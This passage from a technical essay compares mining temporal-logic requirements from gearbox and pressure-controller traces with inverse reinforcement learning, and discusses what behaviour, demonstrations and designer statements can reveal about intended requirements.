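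If the engineer had written down an expected minimum of 1 second, they would investigate the mined value because it is 17 times shorter. But the shortest search gave 1.05 seconds, which would have matched the expectation closely, so this comparison is useful only after a thorough search.

The figure of 0.0586 seconds comes from a trace in which the car shifts from first to third, passing through second. The engineer should check that the simulator's time step is much shorter than this, since otherwise the figure may be an artefact. The throttle signal may explain the quick double shift. Automatic gearboxes usually shift up at lower speeds when the driver uses less throttle. If a driver accelerating hard in first gear suddenly releases the throttle, the car may already be going fast enough for third, and the controller would shift twice in quick succession.

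Next, the engineer looks at traces that barely satisfy the formula, each with 0.06 seconds in second gear. The formula allows the car to shift up through second gear (1-2-3), down through it (3-2-1), or back to the gear it came from (1-2-1 or 3-2-3). Jin and colleagues call the last two sequences undesirable, and they searched for brief ones and found none. The present gearbox may therefore be fine, but the formula would also accept a later version that made these brief shifts repeatedly.

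Before relying on the unsuccessful search, the engineer should count how often the simulated car shifted through gears 1-2-1 or 3-2-3. If it never did, the search provides little evidence about how long the car stays in second gear during those shifts. Even if it did, the search may have missed a violation, because falsifiers are less reliable for gears than for speeds.

The engineer can now compare the mined formula with two alternatives, using the invented minimum of 1 second:

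| Trace | Mined: every visit lasts at least 0.0586 s | Return rule: a visit that returns to the previous gear lasts at least 1 s | General rule: every visit lasts at least 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-1, with 0.06 s in second | satisfied | violated | violated |
| 1-2-3, with 0.06 s in second | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| 1-2-3, with 0.03 s in second | violated | satisfied | violated |

Jin and colleagues have in effect already judged the first trace unacceptable, so the mined formula is too loose. The second trace distinguishes between the other two rules. If a quick pass through second gear is acceptable, the general rule is too strict and the return rule remains. If it isn't, the gearbox has a fault, and the mined formula includes that fault as a requirement. The third trace shows whether passing through second gear needs its own minimum time.

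Someone who knows the car has to decide whether 0.06 seconds in second gear on the way to third is acceptable. A written standard for shift quality might settle the question, as might the engineer who designed the shift table. More simulation runs can't, because the model has no output for how a double shift feels to a passenger. Honfi recommends that generated tests use "observed" instead of "assert", and the same label would suit this formula until someone has made that decision.

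## The comparison with learning reward functions from behaviour

Machine learning researchers face a similar problem when they try to infer what someone wants from how they act. They have proved several results about how much can be inferred this way. Some apply directly to mined requirements, while others depend on an assumption that requirement mining does not make.

### Many rewards fit one behaviour

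In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. The program looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the reverse problem, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

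Learning a reward function from behaviour is difficult mainly because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal for this reward, so it is always a possible answer.

For small problems, Ng and Russell describe all the answers with one condition. Suppose the agent takes action $a_1$ in every state. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another after action $a$, let $R$ list the reward of each state, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Then the agent's behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

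$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0.$$

The term $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the long-run value of each state. The condition therefore means that $a_1$ leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action does. If every state has the same reward, every state has the same value, and the condition holds whatever the agent does.

Ng and Russell choose among the reward functions that fit the observed policy by preferring one under which that policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Miners do something similar when they choose the tightest formula that fits the traces, to avoid returning "true". Both rules give a definite answer, but neither adds information about what someone wants.

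Some of the other answers look quite sensible. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for reaching its charger. A designer could also give it points for every step towards the charger and take away points for every step back, and its best route would be the same. In general, if $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state, the rewards

$$r(s,a)\quad\text{and}\quad r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$$

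lead to the same behaviour, where $s'$ is the next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that behaviour in one environment cannot determine the reward more precisely than this, however much data there is.

According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), observing the same agent in two environments is enough to determine its reward up to a constant, if the environments respond to actions in sufficiently different ways.

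An engineer could try this with the gearbox by putting the same controller in a car with a stronger engine. If the top speed stays the same, the controller is probably enforcing a limit, and if it rises, the old engine probably held the car back. But a limit in the controller could come from a wrong value in a lookup table, which would move to the new car too, so the experiment could not show whether the designer wanted the limit.

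### What people want and how well they pursue it

IRL usually assumes that people act optimally or nearly so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without this assumption. If someone on a diet orders cake, they may have wanted the cake more than to lose weight, or they may have wanted to lose weight more and given in to temptation.

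They represent a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly then has to find a pair for which

$$p(R)=\pi.$$

The policy $\pi$ alone can't rule out any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily solve this, because they can make the same mistakes in each one.

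Acting on a wrong guess can lead to large losses. For any assistant policy, there is a reward function under which the policy's loss is at least half the largest possible loss. The proof uses the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst outcomes, and the same function with its sign reversed. The policy's losses under the two functions add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

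Scientists often deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and show that these pairs are about as simple as any that fit:

- a planner that always produces $\pi$, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
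- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward's sign reversed.

Any pair that fits determines $\pi$, so its description can't be much shorter than a description of $\pi$. A programmer could build each pair in the list from $\pi$ with a few extra lines of code, so its description needn't be much longer.

A realistic account of a person would probably take more code. It would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Even if simplicity didn't favour unrealistic pairs of planner and reward, it would not determine whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it, because reversing the signs of both planner and reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program.

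The claim about realistic accounts is the weakest part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic pair is the shortest. The result that behaviour rules out no reward function doesn't depend on this claim or on program length.

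People nevertheless guess each other's aims all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. They hope that a program given a few of these could learn the rest from data.

### Loose requirements and faulty systems

In requirement mining, the intended requirement takes the place of the reward, and the design process takes the place of the planner. The process turns what the designer wants into a working system, including any mistakes made on the way. The controller whose pressure kept swinging by up to 13 units could have come about in several ways:

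| What the designer wanted | What happened in the design process |
|---|---|
| at most 13 units off target from 3 seconds | the team built it correctly |
| at most 5 units off target from 5 seconds | someone entered a wrong value in a table |
| nothing in particular about the pressure | the swings are a side effect |
| more than 13 units off target at some point after 3 seconds | the team got it backwards |

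The traces are the same in all four cases, so a miner returns the same formula for each. An engineer would dismiss the last row because nobody wants that, but the traces don't show what engineers want.

A team that adopts the mined formula as the requirement is in effect choosing the first row. This resembles choosing the pair in which the reward is 1 for whatever the person did. The controller has no bug when judged by the mined formula, just as the person never makes a mistake under that reward.

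*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that fits this situation. Suppose two worlds produce the same records, but the right answer is different in each. For the controller, these could be a world where the designer wanted 13 units and one where the designer wanted 5. A method that uses only the records gives each answer with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of the two right answers add up to at most 1, so however many records of this kind the method has, it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds.

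The proof also shows that we could tell the worlds apart with a reliable statement from the designer or a good reason to exclude one of them.

Miners that prefer small formulas are less likely to overfit. But this only makes the formula a better prediction of future traces, and the faulty controller's future traces will also stay within 13 units.

The problem is easier when one of the two unknowns is given. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of professional tennis players. The researchers could assume that a server wants to win the game, so they used the choice of serves to estimate what the players believed about their chances. Similarly, engineers who test a system against a written requirement already know what they want, so the traces show how well the system does it. Mining has to be done without knowing what the designer wanted.

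### A controller is not a demonstrator

IRL relies on the assumption that the person is trying to achieve something. A common version is Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\times\text{value})$. They usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes, which become rarer as β increases. With β = 1, someone who takes one of two routes 73% of the time values it about 1 unit more than the other.

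That assumption does not apply to a controller's designer, who wrote the code, perhaps years earlier, but did not choose what happened in each run. In a mining loop, the falsifier chooses the inputs to search for extremes. The gearbox reached 155.5 mph because the falsifier held the throttle open, so the run was not a demonstration of how to drive.

Behaviour also provides less evidence about a requirement than about a reward. When a driver who wants the shortest route takes it, the choice is evidence that they prefer it to every longer route. But a designer who wants a car to stay below 120 mph would be satisfied with 119 or 60, so the car's speed provides little evidence of where the limit is.

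Designers sometimes act like demonstrators. When they release a controller they have retuned, they give some evidence of what they accept. An engineer who records a few runs specifically to show what a system should do is giving real demonstrations.

In one respect, engineers are better off than researchers who study people in general. They can often find the designer and ask.

### How much evidence demonstrations give

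*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) brings the assumption of a demonstrator into temporal logic. The traces come from a teacher who is trying to show a task, and the program looks for the formula that best explains them. Two of the co-authors, Susmit Jha and Ashish Tiwari, also worked on TeLEx.

The idea is to compare the teacher with someone who acts at random. Let $q$ be the probability that random actions satisfy a formula, and let $p$ be the teacher's success rate. If $N_+$ demonstrations satisfy the formula and $N_-$ violate it, the formula's log-likelihood exceeds that of purely random behaviour by

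$$N_+\ln\frac{p}{q}+N_-\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

In practice, the program uses the proportion of successful demonstrations as $p$. The result is in nats, units of evidence based on the natural logarithm, and each nat makes the demonstrations about 2.7 times as likely. If all ten demonstrations satisfy the formula, $p$ is 1 and the expression becomes $10\ln(1/q)$:

| Random actions satisfy the formula | Evidence from ten demonstrations | Demonstrations are more likely by a factor of |
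|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 0.1 nats | 1.1 |
| 50% of the time | 6.9 nats | about 1,000 |
| 10% of the time | 23 nats | 10 billion |

The same ten successes can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the formula. "The car never exceeds 500 mph" would score close to zero, because any controller would stay under that limit. One failure doesn't rule out a formula. If random actions satisfy it 10% of the time and nine of the ten demonstrations do, the evidence is still 17.6 nats.

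The program also needs an assumption about the teacher. With $p$ set to the observed success rate, a formula and its negation get the same score, so "avoid the lava" and "enter the lava" would be equally good explanations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues solve this by assuming that the teacher does at least as well as random, which rules out any formula that the teacher satisfies less often than random actions would. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it excludes explanations in which someone wants the opposite of what they achieve.

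In their experiment, a robot moved around a grid and started with the rule that it must reach a charging tile without touching lava. A human operator gave five demonstrations of a further rule, that the robot must dry off before charging if it has been in water. The program searched 930 formulas in about 95 seconds and returned exactly this rule. The result is encouraging for a teacher who sets out to show a rule, but it is one small example. The researchers had also supplied the relevant signals, such as water and drying tiles, and a set of formulas that contained the right one.

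They also give a reason to learn a formula instead of a reward. In a similar grid, an ordinary IRL method learned a reward that made the robot charge and avoid lava. With one charging tile removed, the best path under the same reward went through lava. A formula that forbids lava would still rule out that path, because it doesn't trade lava against faster charging.

### Why the tightest formula wins

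If several nested formulas fit the same demonstrations, the method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues selects the tightest. They prove that this choice follows from the likelihood, whereas ordinary miners apply it as a rule.

Suppose ten demonstrated drives never exceed 112 mph, and random driving stays below 112 mph in 40% of runs and below 120 mph in 50%. The evidence is 9.2 nats for a limit of 112 and 6.9 for a limit of 120, so the demonstrations are about nine times as likely under the lower limit. Under the model, a teacher who only cared about staying below 120 would drive at random within that limit. One in five of those drives would pass 112, so the chance that none of ten does is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%.

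This argument supports a tight limit only if the teacher uses the whole permitted range. A cautious driver might accept speeds of up to 120 but never go above 100. The argument is weaker still for a controller, because its behaviour is not a random sample of everything its designer would accept.

An engineer could borrow the random baseline to screen mined formulas. They would replace the controller with many random ones, for example by filling its lookup tables with random values, and count how many satisfy each formula. If 99% of the random controllers satisfy a speed limit, the limit probably comes from the engine and is poor evidence that anyone wanted it. If the real gearbox avoids brief shifts from first gear to second and back, and almost none of the random controllers do, that suggests somebody designed it that way.

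A formula can score highly without being the intended requirement. Suppose 10% of random pressure controllers stay within 13 units from 3 seconds onward, and 3% meet the designer's real requirement of staying within 5 units from 5 seconds onward. If ten runs of the faulty controller all satisfy the first formula and violate the second, the score would be 23 nats in favour of the first, which contains the bug. The method would rule out the real requirement because the faulty controller satisfies it less often than random controllers do. The method assumes that the demonstrator is reasonably good at the intended task, and a persistent bug breaks that assumption.

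Later work improves the calculation but still needs demonstrations from someone who is trying to do the task. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) estimates how probable each specification is, using a model in which the demonstrator's choices depend only on what has already happened. A compact encoding reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of the demonstration. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2021) searches much larger sets of specifications by combining a model of the demonstrator with an existing tool that learns from labelled examples.

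### Reading a stated goal as evidence

Even a reward function written by the designer may not capture what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence about the designer's goal, not as the goal itself.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice, who designs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is only dirt and grass, so she never thinks about lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may later drive into lava. In her tests, a reward that penalizes lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote. The robot should therefore be uncertain whether Alice wants it to avoid lava.

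The method assumes that designers tend to pick rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. If $\tilde r$ is the written reward, $r^*$ the true one and $\tilde M$ the test environment, then

$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\big(\beta\times\text{average true reward of the behaviour that }\tilde r\text{ produces in }\tilde M\big).$$

Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. In simulations where 5% of the test map was lava, robots that used these probabilities and planned for the worst case entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward. The same caution would make a robot avoid a pot of gold if Alice had not thought of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated the designer and say that studies with people are still needed.

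An engineer can't read a mined formula in quite this way, because an algorithm calculated its numbers from the system, and nobody picked them for their effects. The formula depends on the designer's wishes only through the system, so it can't provide more evidence of those wishes than the system's behaviour does.

People do choose other parts of a mined requirement, though, and it makes sense to read those choices as evidence of what they intended. If an engineer picks a settling-time template and tests it only with step inputs at a constant engine speed, the formula should be treated as reliable under those conditions and uncertain under others.

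Choosing between several tight formulas also gives evidence of what the designer intended. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer knows the true reward implicitly and selects a written one from a set of options. An engineer does much the same when choosing how to trade settling time against accuracy. But all the engineer's options come from the same controller, so the choice doesn't show that any of them is good enough.

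A reviewer's approval is also evidence, and its strength depends on how often the reviewer would approve a wrong formula. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, Python programmers accepted 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones. If engineers were equally accurate with formulas, one approval would provide $\ln(0.74/0.51)$, or about 0.4 nats, of evidence.

### Wrong assumptions about the designer

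To estimate the intended limit from a mined one, an engineer has to assume how much margin the designer left. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and the engineer can't detect the error from the traces.

Similar errors occur in inverse reinforcement learning. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the model in which people act perfectly optimally is not robust to any misspecification, while Boltzmann rationality tolerates many kinds. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a wide class of models, including Boltzmann rationality, is not robust to any error in the discount factor. A small mistake about how much people care about the future can therefore lead to an inferred reward far from the true one.

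The data may not reveal that a learned reward is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that, under the usual noisy model of behaviour, some reward always explains a policy that gives every action some chance. If people don't follow that model, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the one they have. Similarly, a miner can return a tight formula for a system with a bug, so finding one is not evidence that the system works as intended.

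Even when an agent's goal is known, that is sometimes not enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this problem for agents that are competent, try to maximize a known measure of success, and understand the effects of their actions in the environment where researchers observe them.

In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two models of how the system might understand the disease both fit all the observations, but they differ for hypothetical patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. For these patients, treatment 1 scores 0.8 on average and treatment 0 scores 0.2 under one model, while under the other the scores are 0.4 and 0.8. The observations therefore don't show which treatment the system would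 choose for these patients. In other cases the data can rule out some choices, especially if the new conditions were already common in the observations.

This is another reason to record the tested inputs for a mined formula. Even if the designer confirms the formula for those inputs, it may not describe what the system does, or should do, under different ones.

### Learning from choices and from earlier versions

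If behaviour isn't enough, an engineer could show people pairs of traces and ask which they prefer. These answers need interpretation too. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a choice between two options, A and B, as

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose A})}{P(\text{choose B})}=\text{attention}\times(\text{value of A}-\text{value of B})+\text{default},$$

where the default is a tendency to pick A regardless of its value. If someone picks A 80% of the time, the left side is about 1.39. All of these explanations fit:

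| Attention | Value of A minus value of B | Default towards A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2.39 |
| 0 | any number | 1.39 |

In the second row, the person thinks B is better and still usually picks A. More answers of the same kind would only make the 80% estimate more precise. This matters for reviewing requirements because people in some of the earlier experiments tended to approve whatever they saw. An engineer could check for a default answer by rewording the question, for example asking "is this unacceptable?" instead of "is this acceptable?" for half of the traces.

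Comparisons also reveal only differences in reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes rewards learned from human comparisons as partially identified and limited to the kinds of options that people compared. A preference for 5 units of pressure over 13 doesn't show whether 13 is acceptable, so an engineer has to ask about that amount directly.

A controller's history may be better evidence of what its designer intended than its latest version, because designers learn as they go and replace versions they don't like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses what an observer can infer about the preferences of someone who is still learning to act well.

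The first case is a learner whose average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can do nearly as well as this learner by assuming that the learner's last action was the best one. But no method can always recover how good the other actions are, because a learner may settle on the best action without trying the others often enough to show how they compare.

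If the learner instead becomes Boltzmann-rational over time, the observer can recover more about the rewards, because the learner keeps choosing worse actions at a rate that depends on how much worse they are. To do this, the observer must know β. It must also fix the sum of the rewards over all actions, because adding the same amount to every reward would not change the learner's choices.

For a gearbox, these results tentatively suggest that it is reasonable to guess the designers liked the final version best of those they tried. A change log with reasons would be more useful, because it might show that they rejected a version for shifting too abruptly. A series of released versions is unlikely to show how abrupt a shift has to be before the designers would reject it, and every version could contain the same unnoticed bug.

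### Uncertain recordings and uncertain aims

Recent methods for learning temporal logic formulas can handle recordings with errors. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) considers traces with faulty sensor readings or lost data. Each step of a trace records which of several statements are true, such as "the valve is open". For each recording, the program considers every trace that differs from it in at most $k$ of these truth values, where the engineer sets $k$. The formula has to fit at least one trace from each group, apart from a permitted share of exceptions.

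A trace with two steps and two statements has four entries, so $k = 1$ gives five possible traces. With 20 steps, three statements and $k = 2$, there are 1,831. Fahim and colleagues report that when the recordings contain errors, their method recovers formulas closer to the known correct ones than existing methods do.

They assume, though, that the positive traces represent desired behaviour, and are uncertain only about whether sensors recorded it correctly. A real fault can look the same as a recording error. Suppose a valve opens for one step when it should stay shut. With $k = 1$, the program may treat this as a bad reading and return "the valve always stays shut". That could well be what the designer intended, but the engineer would have no sign that the valve had really opened. With $k = 0$ and no permitted exceptions, the formula would have to allow the valve to open.

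Some uncertainty about intent would remain even with perfect recordings, because every recording ends. Gupta and colleagues give the formulas "eventually $p$ holds forever" and "$p$ holds again and again without end". If $p$ means that the pressure is on target, then over unlimited time the first formula requires the controller to settle, while the second also allows it to keep swinging through its target. On a finite trace, both are true exactly when $p$ holds at the last step.

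Many learning programs choose the simplest such formula. Gupta and colleagues argue that using the designer's explanation is better, and Armstrong and Mindermann's results support them. A designer who says "the pressure should settle" has ruled out the endless swings, which no finite recording could do.
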